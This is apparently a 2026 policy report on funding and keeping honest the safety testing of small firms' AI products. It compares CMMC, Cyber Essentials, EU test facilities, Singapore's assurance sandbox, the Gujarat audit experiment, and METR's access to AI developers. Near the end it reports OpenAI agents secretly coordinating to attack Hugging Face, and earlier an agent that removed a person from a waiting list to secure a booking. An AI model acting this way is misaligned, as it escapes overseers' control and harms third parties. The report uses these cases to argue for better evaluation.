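In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2, with two yearly confirmations, would cost a small contractor $104,670 and a larger one $117,768. The cost is nearly fixed, since the larger company would pay only 13% more. It would equal 5.2% of one year's revenue for a small firm with $2 million in revenue and 0.06% for a larger firm with $200 million.

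The Pentagon's estimate of $104,670 left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that supports small firms, included that cost. SBA (2026) estimated that the total can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. A grant of $104,670 would therefore cover only 18% of the larger total. Even if the outside assessment accounted for the whole $205,200 difference between the two SBA figures, about two thirds of the larger total would come from other costs.

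SBA's figures are probably near the top of the range. Davies said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, which is about $70,000 each if spread over 100,000 companies. SBA's figure of $593,800 over three years is about $198,000 a year. SBA also had a reason to stress the burden, because it was campaigning for relief.

The more basic disagreement is whether the cost of meeting the old requirements should count at all. Contractors that obeyed the rules from the start have already spent most of this money, while those that wrongly claimed to comply saved it and could use the savings to underbid them. Outside assessments would remove that advantage. Suspending them therefore helps noncompliant contractors most, although it also saves compliant ones the assessor's fee.

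The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessors, also says that the largest costs come from putting the security measures in place and maintaining them. It had to go through the process itself, and its five main difficulties included paying an outside company to run its security, buying a government version of Microsoft's cloud software, and writing policies and other documents. It also paid for a practice assessment.

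The Cyber AB has an interest in defending the assessments, but its account of its own self-assessment is useful because it is unflattering. The organisation found that its staff had been less rigorous than the outsiders who came later. It blames a conflict of interest, because any fault security staff report to their managers can look like their own failure.

### Who gets the money back

The Cyber AB points out that defence contractors can charge these costs back to the government. If the Pentagon's contract reimburses a company's costs, the company can include a share of its security spending. Under a fixed-price contract, it can recover the money only by bidding higher, and may then lose to a rival.

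Suppose a firm spends $150,000 a year on compliance and makes 40% of its sales under contracts that reimburse costs. If it spreads the spending evenly across its sales, it gets $60,000 back. A small subcontractor that sells parts at fixed prices may get nothing. A newcomer also has to pay before it wins its first contract, because the certificate is a condition of the award.

Free help covers only part of the work. Project Spectrum, a Pentagon programme that offers advice, training and help with documents, had 21,535 companies in July 2025. About 1,600 participants were using the National Security Agency's free threat warnings and network checks. The Pentagon also pairs small firms with experienced contractors, but it had only 65 pairs, according to GAO. Some states, including Maryland and Michigan, have paid part of small contractors' costs.

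The Cyber AB suggests two larger forms of help. The government could offer grants or tax credits for the security measures themselves, or small firms could do their sensitive work on a secure system run by the government or a main contractor. The shared system seems better for very small firms, because 50 firms could use one well-protected network instead of building 50. An AI equivalent would be a hosting service with logging, access controls and safety filters already in place.

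### Too few assessors

Davies justified the suspension partly by comparing more than 100,000 companies with about 100 approved assessors. This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it was, because the assessors are firms, which employed more than 1,100 certified people by August 2026, according to the Cyber AB.

Even so, assessors couldn't have met the demand in November. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete about 2,200 a month. They had completed roughly 2,000 since early 2025, or a little over 100 a month, although demand was also low because most contracts didn't yet require a certificate.

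The shortage might not have lasted. The number of certified individuals rose from 633 in December 2025 to more than 1,100 eight months later, a rate that would double it about every ten months. If a team of three needs two weeks for each assessment, 80,000 contractors would require about 3,200 people. At the same rate of growth, the programme would have had that many by the end of 2027. This supports the Cyber AB's claim that there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028, and is a reason to introduce the requirement more slowly rather than suspend it.

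Some simple changes could also make more assessments possible. The Cyber AB wants to let teams of two assess contractors and to replace the government's background checks on assessors, which take months, with commercial ones. It also wants to let assessors check only the changes when a contractor significantly alters its network. At present the contractor has to pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The same rule would be far worse for AI developers, who may change their models every few weeks.

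### Did small firms leave defence work?

The evidence that CMMC drove small firms away is thin. SBA says the pressures caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, which doesn't separate firms that left from those that only considered it. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the pause would keep companies that the programme would otherwise force out, but that was a prediction. Small firms were also leaving defence work for other reasons before the first CMMC assessments. The number receiving Pentagon contracts fell by more than 40% between 2011 and 2020.

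Still, some firms would have had good reason to leave. On SBA's higher estimate, certification costs $198,000 a year, which equals the profit on $1.3 million of defence sales at a 15% margin. A contractor that sells less than $1.3 million a year to the Pentagon and can't recover the cost is better off without the contracts. A grant for the full price of the assessment would lower the break-even point only to $1.1 million.

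Exempting these firms would be risky even though they are small. A ten-person workshop may hold drawings of the same missile part as a company with ten thousand staff, and a thief needs only one copy.

### Paying for repairs as well as tests

In both countries, the firm itself pays for much of the work that makes it safer. In Britain this work usually costs little, because the five controls mostly involve changing settings and replacing old software. In the United States it can cost several times the assessor's fee. A subsidy for AI red-teaming could leave the same gap, since a developer that learns of a dangerous flaw may not have the money to fix it.

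Suppose a government has £3.2 million for AI tests at £16,000 each. One test in five finds a severe flaw that costs £40,000 to fix, and half of the affected developers can't afford the repair. If the fund pays only for tests, it can buy 200, which find 40 flaws, and developers fix 20. If it also pays for repairs that developers can't afford, it can buy only 160 tests, but developers fix all 32 flaws found. Some developers would understate what they can afford, but even if the fund paid for every repair, it could buy about 133 tests and developers would still fix 26 or 27 flaws.

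Repair grants are harder to justify if most repairs are cheap. A developer might stop the pharmacy assistant from giving wrong doses by changing its instructions in an afternoon, and a grant would then add little except paperwork. A fund could start by paying only for tests and add repair money once it knew what the evaluators were finding.

### A fixed list and an open-ended search

Cyber Essentials is easy to subsidise because the government knows in advance what an adviser has to do. There are five controls, the firm either has them or doesn't, and 20 hours is usually a reasonable allowance. Red-teaming has no clear end, because another week of testing might find another serious flaw. If an evaluator finds nothing, the government can't easily tell whether the product is safe or the evaluator made little effort.

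But a fixed list leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Davies complained that CMMC ignored the computers that run factory machines, although the Pentagon depends on its suppliers' factories. An AI firm could hold Cyber Essentials Plus while its product gave customers dangerous advice, because the certificate covers the firm's computers and accounts, not the behaviour of its model.

The Cyber AB says contractors often skip simulated attacks because they cost so much, and it suggests a list of approved testers with shared costs or controlled prices. It warns that requiring the tests without such help would add another cost burden.

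A government could fund both kinds of check for AI firms within a set budget. An adviser could spend two days confirming that a developer keeps logs, controls who can change the model's instructions, protects any model weights and has someone on call to switch the product off. An evaluator could then spend eight days attacking the product, starting with the most serious harms. Fixing the number of days keeps the cost predictable, and publishing it helps customers judge how thorough the search was.

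### What a buyer's requirement adds

A subsidy makes a certificate cheaper, but a firm with no use for one may still decline to spend time on it. A customer's requirement gives the firm a reason to get certified. One of Britain's largest wealth management companies asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to the NCSC. Other security measures may explain part of that fall. If all 2,800 businesses complied, their certificates would equal 9% of the 2024 total. Several large British banks have also agreed to promote the certificate to their suppliers.

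A similar request from hospitals or pharmacy chains could do more for AI testing than a grant to developers. The buyer also has to accept some of the cost, since suppliers will raise their prices or drop out. The Pentagon could require an expensive certificate because many contractors had no other customer of its size. A single pharmacy paying £2,000 a year for a subscription has no such power, and a £16,000 test would cost as much as eight years of its payments.

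The requirement also has to last. More than 110 assessment firms, most of them small businesses, trained staff and paid for their own certification because the Pentagon had promised them customers. About 2,000 contractors bought assessments early, and some of their competitors may now never need one. Davies said the contractors' money was well spent because it made them more secure, which is true of what they spent on security measures but much less true of the assessor's fee. The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to keep recognising existing certificates, and warns that the assessment firms won't survive another long pause. A government that wants more AI evaluators could reduce that risk by committing to buy a minimum number of tests each year, even if it later delays the requirement for developers.

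## Subsidised AI testing in Europe and Singapore

Some governments already help small firms get AI products tested. The EU and its member states have set aside more than €220 million for test sites that charge small firms a reduced price or nothing. Singapore introduces firms to evaluators and mostly leaves the two sides to agree a price. Both programmes also cover much besides safety. There seem to be no published figures on how many of the tests would have happened without the programmes.

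### Europe's four networks of test sites

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are networks of hospitals, farms, factories and research institutes where companies can test AI software and robots in realistic conditions. TEF-Health covers health care, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, and CitCom.ai covers cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission. The EU pays half the costs, and national governments pay most of the rest.

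TEF-Health has 52 partners in nine countries, led by Charité, Berlin's university hospital. AI-MATTERS offers manufacturers about 290 services, according to Ritzau's *European Testing and Experimentation Facilities (xTEF) are open for business*. The TEFs are for products that work in the laboratory but still need trials in real conditions before they go on sale.

Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* explains how the discount works. The test sites in each country draw up a price list. Large companies pay the listed price, and SMEs pay less. The difference counts as state aid, and the site gives the SME a record of the amount. The SME doesn't have to pay the full price and then claim money back, which helps start-ups that are short of cash.

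The European Commission originally expected SMEs to use the TEFs for free, but the discount now varies. AI-MATTERS advertised free access for start-ups and SMEs in June 2025, according to Barbieri's *TEF* (2025). Services at agrifoodTEF are free or discounted, according to Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future*. TEF-Health's Belgian partners mostly offer a discount of about a quarter.

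### One firm's route through TEF-Health

Suppose the maker of the pharmacy assistant is Belgian and wants ten days of testing. According to TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), the company can get the reduced price if it is an SME established in an EU country and has received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three fiscal years. It must also be able to pay the rest of the bill. The state aid limit applies separately in each country, so German aid wouldn't rule out a Belgian discount.

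The company applies on a short online form. If the test site accepts, the two agree on the work and sign a contract. Afterwards both fill in an evaluation form. The company keeps the rights to its product.

Getting free help in France is harder. The Health Data Hub, a French public body that gives researchers access to health data, invited applications between January and April 2026. Its *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026) sets the same €300,000 limit but excludes companies with any shareholders outside the EU or the European Economic Area. A start-up with one small American investor would be ineligible. The product must also have reached level 5 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, meaning it has worked in a setting close to its intended one.

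A jury then scores each eligible application from 1 to 7 on thirteen criteria. It can't give a 4, so it must decide whether an application is above or below expectations.

| What the jury scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Novelty, medical need and technical soundness | 30% |
| The team's expertise and the project's maturity | 25% |
| Fit with the services on offer | 20% |
| Involvement of users, accessibility and ethics | 15% |
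| Staff and other resources | 10% |

The first SME to receive a TEF-Health service was Median Technologies, which makes AI software for reading medical scans. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, examined how the company develops and evaluates its software. *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LNE read the design documents, the risk analysis and the evaluation plan. LNE identified missing information and used these gaps to prepare questions for the developers.

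This is close to a safety audit of the company's methods, but a full audit would also have to test the product, because documents can't show how the software handles an unusual scan.

Neither the Belgian conditions nor the French call requires a company to fix a dangerous flaw, whereas employers who accept OSHA's free visits must fix serious hazards. The French call leaves the contract terms to the two sides, so a government that wanted to require fixes could do so there.

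### What a ten-day test costs

CETIC, a Belgian research centre, charges €1,144 a day for testing an AI model, or €858 for an eligible SME. Two other Belgian partners offer similar services. These are the costs of ten days at May 2026 prices, assuming eight-hour days where a partner charges by the hour:

| Service | Full price | SME price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETIC, AI model testing and validation | €11,440 | €8,580 | €2,860 |
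| Multitel, AI model performance evaluation | €10,000–13,000 | €7,000–10,000 | €3,000 |
| VITO, AI evaluation | €14,000 | €0–8,000 | €6,000–14,000 |

Even CETIC's full price is well below the £1,600 a day that a British supplier charges for AI penetration testing, although the services differ. A Belgian firm with €1 million in revenue would spend 1.1% of that revenue on CETIC's test at full price and 0.9% with the discount.

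The firm's own staff also have to give the evaluator access, supply test data, answer questions and fix faults. If that took an engineer fifteen days at €400 a day, it would add €6,000. The test would then cost €17,440 at full price and €14,580 with the 25% discount, a saving of only 16%. The French call doesn't cover staff time either, and the jury marks applicants down if they can't spare the staff.

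### Which services check safety?

The Belgian price list has 44 services, and most of them help a company build a product or bring it to market.

| Type of service | Examples |
|---|---|
| Similar to a safety audit | Evaluation of AI software quality, AI evaluation |
| Similar to red-teaming | Vulnerability scanning and penetration testing |
| Preparation for approval | Plan for a conformity assessment, regulatory support |
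| Product development | AI model development, hardware and software design, scientific communication |

Judging by the services' titles, only two involve attacking a product, and both are cybersecurity tests. They would help find a way into the pharmacy company's customer records, but are less likely to find a question that makes the assistant recommend a wrong dose. The company would have to ask for that kind of test as part of an AI evaluation.

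The TEFs concentrate on AI that runs in devices such as robots, partly because the Commission planned them in 2021, before chatbots became popular. The Commission's work programme for 2025 to 2027 includes money for adding generative AI, according to *The Digital Europe Programme* (European Commission, 2025).

The free French services are for studies that test a medical product on health data. The Health Data Hub helps a company with the legal steps, gives it a secure workspace with computing power for three years, and can review its study plan or analyse the results. Such a study could reveal a serious safety problem, such as a diagnostic tool missing disease in older patients. But it tests the product in normal use, without anyone trying to make it fail.

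A TEF doesn't replace a certification body, so a company that needs a notified body's approval has to pay for that separately. The preparation could still keep a start-up's application from being rejected as incomplete.

### Would firms have paid anyway?

With staff time included, CETIC's discount changes a firm's decision only if the firm values the test within a narrow range, from €14,580 to €17,440.

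Suppose 100 small firms value a ten-day test at amounts spread evenly from zero to €28,600. At full price, 39 of them would buy it. With the discount, 49 would, so about 20% of the subsidised tests would be extra. If the test were free, 79 firms would take it and 51% of the tests would be extra. But each extra test would cost the public about €22,600 if tests were free, compared with €14,000 under the discount, because the public would also pay the full price for the 39 firms that would have bought a test anyway.

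This assumes that evaluators have time for everyone. If they could do only 39 tests, either subsidy would change which firms got tested, but not the number of tests. The French call has this problem because the number of awards depends on how many projects the Health Data Hub can handle.

When places are limited, the choice of firms matters more than the size of the discount, and the French scoring favours strong firms. Suppose a well-staffed company scores 6 on every criterion. Another company, whose product could do more harm, scores 3 for its team and resources and 6 on everything else, which gives it 4.95 overall. The first company ranks higher, although it is probably better able to pay for help itself. None of the thirteen criteria covers how much harm the product could do or whether the company would have paid the full price.

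The jury has good reason to consider staffing, because a company that can't finish its study wastes a place. But the scheme exists to bring new medical products to market. A fund for safety testing could instead set a minimum standard for staffing, then rank the companies that meet it by how much harm their products could do and how little they can afford to pay.

### How many firms the TEFs have helped

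There seems to be no public count of the firms that have used the TEFs. The Commission reports that its innovation hubs, which help local firms adopt digital technology, have served more than 54,600 companies, but it gives no such figure in its description of the TEFs. The four TEFs' combined budget would come to about €110,000 per firm if they helped 2,000 firms in total, or €22,000 if they helped 10,000. Some of the money buys equipment that later users will share.

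Simmonds and colleagues evaluated the whole EU programme that funds the TEFs. They found that setting prices SMEs can afford was a "significant challenge", because overheads differ between sites and state aid rules affect the final price. Firms that want to use a site in another country face extra complications. They recommend incentives for SMEs to use the facilities and suggest vouchers that firms could spend across borders.

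A voucher would be an improvement for a firm whose country has no suitable evaluator. But the chapter on the TEFs relies on documents, published success stories and interviews, mostly with the organisations that run such facilities. It doesn't compare firms that used a TEF with similar firms that didn't, so it can't show whether firms would have run the tests anyway or whether the tests made products safer.

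### When the funding ends

TEF-Health began in January 2023 as a five-year project, and its free services last only as long as its funding. Unless governments extend that funding, the subsidised help will stop around the end of 2027. The AI Act's main duties for medical devices start in August 2028, so many small firms could lose the discount about seven months before they most need it.

The price of CETIC's test would then rise by a third for an SME, from €858 to €1,144 a day. The French services would go from free to full price.

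The Commission required the TEFs to plan for this from the start, but selling enough tests could be difficult. The Commission expected a typical site to receive about €10 million over the project, half of it from the EU. A site that needed €2 million a year to keep running would have to sell about 1,750 days a year at €1,144 a day, or 175 ten-day tests. It might need less than that, because part of the original money went on equipment. But a site that depended on fees would still have good reason to look for large clients, who can buy more days than a start-up.

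### Singapore's matching service

Singapore started by helping firms find testers. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. They came from Singapore and eight other places. At least some of the testing firms worked for free, gaining experience and possible future customers.

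The pilot tested finished applications, such as a chatbot connected to a company's records, rather than the underlying models. Participants reported that the right tests depend heavily on the application, since a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service desk. Connecting a model to existing data and software creates more places where something can go wrong. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

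In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A firm applies, and the AI Verify Foundation introduces it to suitable evaluators. The firm chooses one and negotiates the terms, and the two then have three months to finish the test and write a case study. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that the case study covers the methods, difficulties and effort, but the test results stay confidential. Regulators see the results only if the firm or the evaluator asks to share them.

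Confidentiality probably encourages firms to take part, as it does with OSHA's free visits. But a customer who reads the case study can learn only how the evaluator tested a product, not whether the product did well. The sandbox doesn't certify anything either, so taking part is weak evidence that a product is safe.

The introductions and guidance are free, but the evaluator can charge. In 2025 the foundation said it was "working towards" paying part of firms' fees for testing done in Singapore. There seems to be no later announcement that these grants began. The government does pay firms to build AI products. In one programme, DISG, Singapore's office for the digital industry, covers 70% of a company's consulting costs, up to S$105,000. A start-up could therefore get public money to develop an assistant and then have to pay the whole cost of an outside test.

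Participation has been modest. Evaluators had tested 30 applications between the start of the pilot and May 2026, according to Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. If that total includes the pilot's 17, only 13 firms joined in the following year. One reason may be that fewer evaluators were willing to work for free. Another may be the tighter entry conditions, which now require an application to add to what the foundation knows about testing.

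That condition makes sense for a government that wants to learn how to test AI, but it would work badly in a safety subsidy. The first AI pharmacy assistant might qualify because it was new, and the tenth might not, even though its customers could be in just as much danger.

### Paying the evaluators instead

Governments can also subsidise the firms that do the testing. Singapore says that technical testing services "remain in short supply" and that businesses struggle to identify competent evaluators, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms. It charges them nothing, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation*.

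Each accreditation lasts one year and covers only certain kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A small developer with no expert on its staff can therefore avoid hiring a cybersecurity evaluator to test medical advice. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that applicants must prove their financial health and track record as well as their technical skill. This protects customers from an evaluator going bankrupt mid-test, but it could also keep out new evaluators and prolong the shortage.

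Britain announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. It supports suppliers that develop new ways of checking AI systems, and gives nothing directly to the developers who buy the checks. At £1,600 a day, the same money would pay for about 690 ten-day tests. If the fund led to a method that cut a ten-day test to six days, each customer could save £6,400, and total savings would exceed £11 million after about 1,720 tests.

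That could make the fund a much better investment than paying for tests directly, but only if the new methods work and evaluators pass on the savings. When evaluators are scarce, they may keep their prices high. The fund also does little for a start-up that needs a test this year.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science ministry to give information, administrative help or money to small firms that want their AI verified or certified. But the law doesn't oblige the ministry to pay, set a budget or fix a share of the cost.

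Another part of the same law, which may matter more, requires public bodies to give priority to verified products when they use "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring. Developers of such systems should also try to get them verified before release. This could push firms that sell to public hospitals to get tested, much as large customers in Britain push suppliers to get Cyber Essentials certification, but only if buyers follow the rule and small suppliers can find an evaluator.

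### Free software and the people to run it

Some public support costs nothing extra for each additional user. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models, and a large collection of ready-made tests. The AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, which runs standard benchmarks and helps people red-team a chatbot. The foundation also has a starter kit that explains how to test for made-up answers, harmful content, leaks of private data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to get round safeguards.

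In October 2026 Singapore added a kit for AI agents, which covers identifying risks, designing tests, reading logs and monitoring the agent after launch. The kit emphasises the steps an agent takes. Chee describes an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent got the booking might have counted this as a success.

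Someone still has to write the tests that suit a particular product. A standard benchmark can measure whether a model knows the right dose of a common medicine, but it won't include a pharmacy company's own instructions, its connection to prescription records or the questions its customers ask. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the pilot's evaluators, said that running tests and calculating scores was easy, but knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was hard. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) notes that the specialist skills are often scarce.

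A twelve-person company could have an engineer learn the software. If that took twenty days at €400 a day, it would cost €8,000, almost as much as CETIC's discounted test. The engineer would also be checking colleagues' work. The training would pay off if the company tested every new version itself and hired an outside evaluator only for major releases.

Free software can also make the evaluator's work cheaper. If it cut CETIC's ten-day test by two and a half days, a firm would save €2,860, the same amount the Belgian discount saves it now. Every customer could benefit, including firms that are too large for the discount or have foreign shareholders. Evaluators would also have time for more tests.

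## Who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and AI evaluators

Cheaper tests are of little use if evaluators hide what they find. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one after a bad report, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. The auditors became much more honest, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution.

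Paying AI evaluators from a shared fund could also make them more honest. This matters most when a customer, regulator or court relies on the result. But a shared fund wouldn't make evaluators fully independent, because they would still depend on developers for access.

### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired its own audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

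*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the court tried to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

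These rules didn't work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

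An audit team could serve up to 15 plants, so it didn't have to depend on any one of them. This did little to discourage lenient audits, because a reputation for leniency attracted other plants too.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them in the textile industry, around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random used a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

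Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

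Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. These approximate figures, calculated from the results of Duflo and colleagues, cover all the pollutants they studied:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
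| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors had hidden roughly two thirds of the readings that broke the limit under the old system, but hid only about one in seven under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This shows that the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

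### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in plants under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that the four economists belong to, reports a fall of 28%. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

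The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's records suggest that these plants improved because an honest report was a serious threat only to them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

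A parallel experiment raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year per plant. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator sent more warnings but imposed few extra penalties, and that pollution didn't fall significantly. Subsidising more AI tests could also do little if nobody acts on what evaluators find.

The experiment also suggests that making audits free may not get more firms to take part, because price doesn't seem to have been what stopped plants from submitting reports. Plants under the new system paid their auditors nothing, yet only 70% of them submitted a report in each year. Under the old system, 74% did so in the first year and 64% in the second, and the difference between the systems wasn't statistically significant in either year. Some of the plants that didn't submit had closed or thought the rule didn't apply to them. Others may have preferred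 the risk of a penalty to an honest report.

### Which parts of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. So the experiment can't show, for example, how much random assignment would have achieved without re-checks.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Auditors under the old system reported no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped, because auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps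 because they realised that someone might check them there too.

Higher fees alone would probably have done little. Auditors could have kept the extra money, or returned part of it to the plants, and gone on inventing results. Paying auditors from a central fund has a similar weakness if plants can still choose a lenient one. Random assignment without a fixed fee would leave auditors free to demand payment for a good report. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard these measures as complementary, which is sensible but is based on economic reasoning rather than the experiment.

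In their companion report, the researchers estimated that making audits more honest added about $400 per plant a year for proper measurements and another $180 for re-checks, which roughly doubled the cost of an audit. They tentatively valued the lower pollution at about $7,300 per plant, far more than the extra cost, but the value of cleaner air and water in Gujarat was so uncertain that they couldn't rule out that the reform had no net benefit.

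Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any say, and the plants pay a fixed price. There seems to be no published measurement of how honest the audits have been since then. Results could worsen if the people re-checking audits started colluding with auditors.

### An AI inquiry without a fee

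The most prominent AI evaluators have tried to avoid the conflict of interest by refusing fees. One of them, the nonprofit METR, investigated in July and August 2026 how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during safety testing.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The investigators had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them.

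METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because METR couldn't spend it on salaries. But without the free use, METR would have had to find $400,000 or examine much less of the evidence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) also points out that the analysis used a model from the same family as some of the attackers. A model from another company would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its confidential records to a competitor.

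The $400,000 works out at about $300 per agent record, though some of it paid for other experiments. Investigating a small firm would cost far less. At the same rate, reading 50 records would cost about $15,000, roughly the price of a ten-day test from CETIC, the Belgian research centre.

METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern had influenced its wording, editing and redactions. It stood by its conclusions, but an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on that developer for future invitations.

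The invitation also set the limits of the inquiry. OpenAI's own response to the incident was out of scope, as was the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps, so they had some influence over what they saw.

### Who decides what the public can read?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR more permanent access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, and could use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, such as that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under this arrangement, but it can require narrow redactions.

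Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments, but consultancies normally charge for their work.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The evaluators can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

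Three pieces of METR's work show how differently such rights can operate in practice:

| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's rights | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, August | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Nothing else important beyond what the report notes |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic could redact anything or block publication | Nothing |
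| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the worst terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had seen only Anthropic's internal report and had agreed to the work before the new access arrangement. Even so, they made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without changing any conclusions.

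METR had much deeper access for the November assessment, so Anthropic had more confidential information to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and describe which findings depended on that evidence.

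That right to disclose redactions is valuable because it shows readers how much they have to take on trust, but it doesn't let them check METR's reasoning. The evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions. One solution would be to let a second evaluator see the full evidence and publish whether it agrees, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat.

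Small developers are unlikely to get this kind of help. METR's staff can study only a few companies, and it makes sense for them to choose those with the most capable models. The maker of the pharmacy assistant will probably have to pay an evaluator.

### California's voluntary system

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws about organisations that audit AI. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations". SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and creates a voluntary system, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

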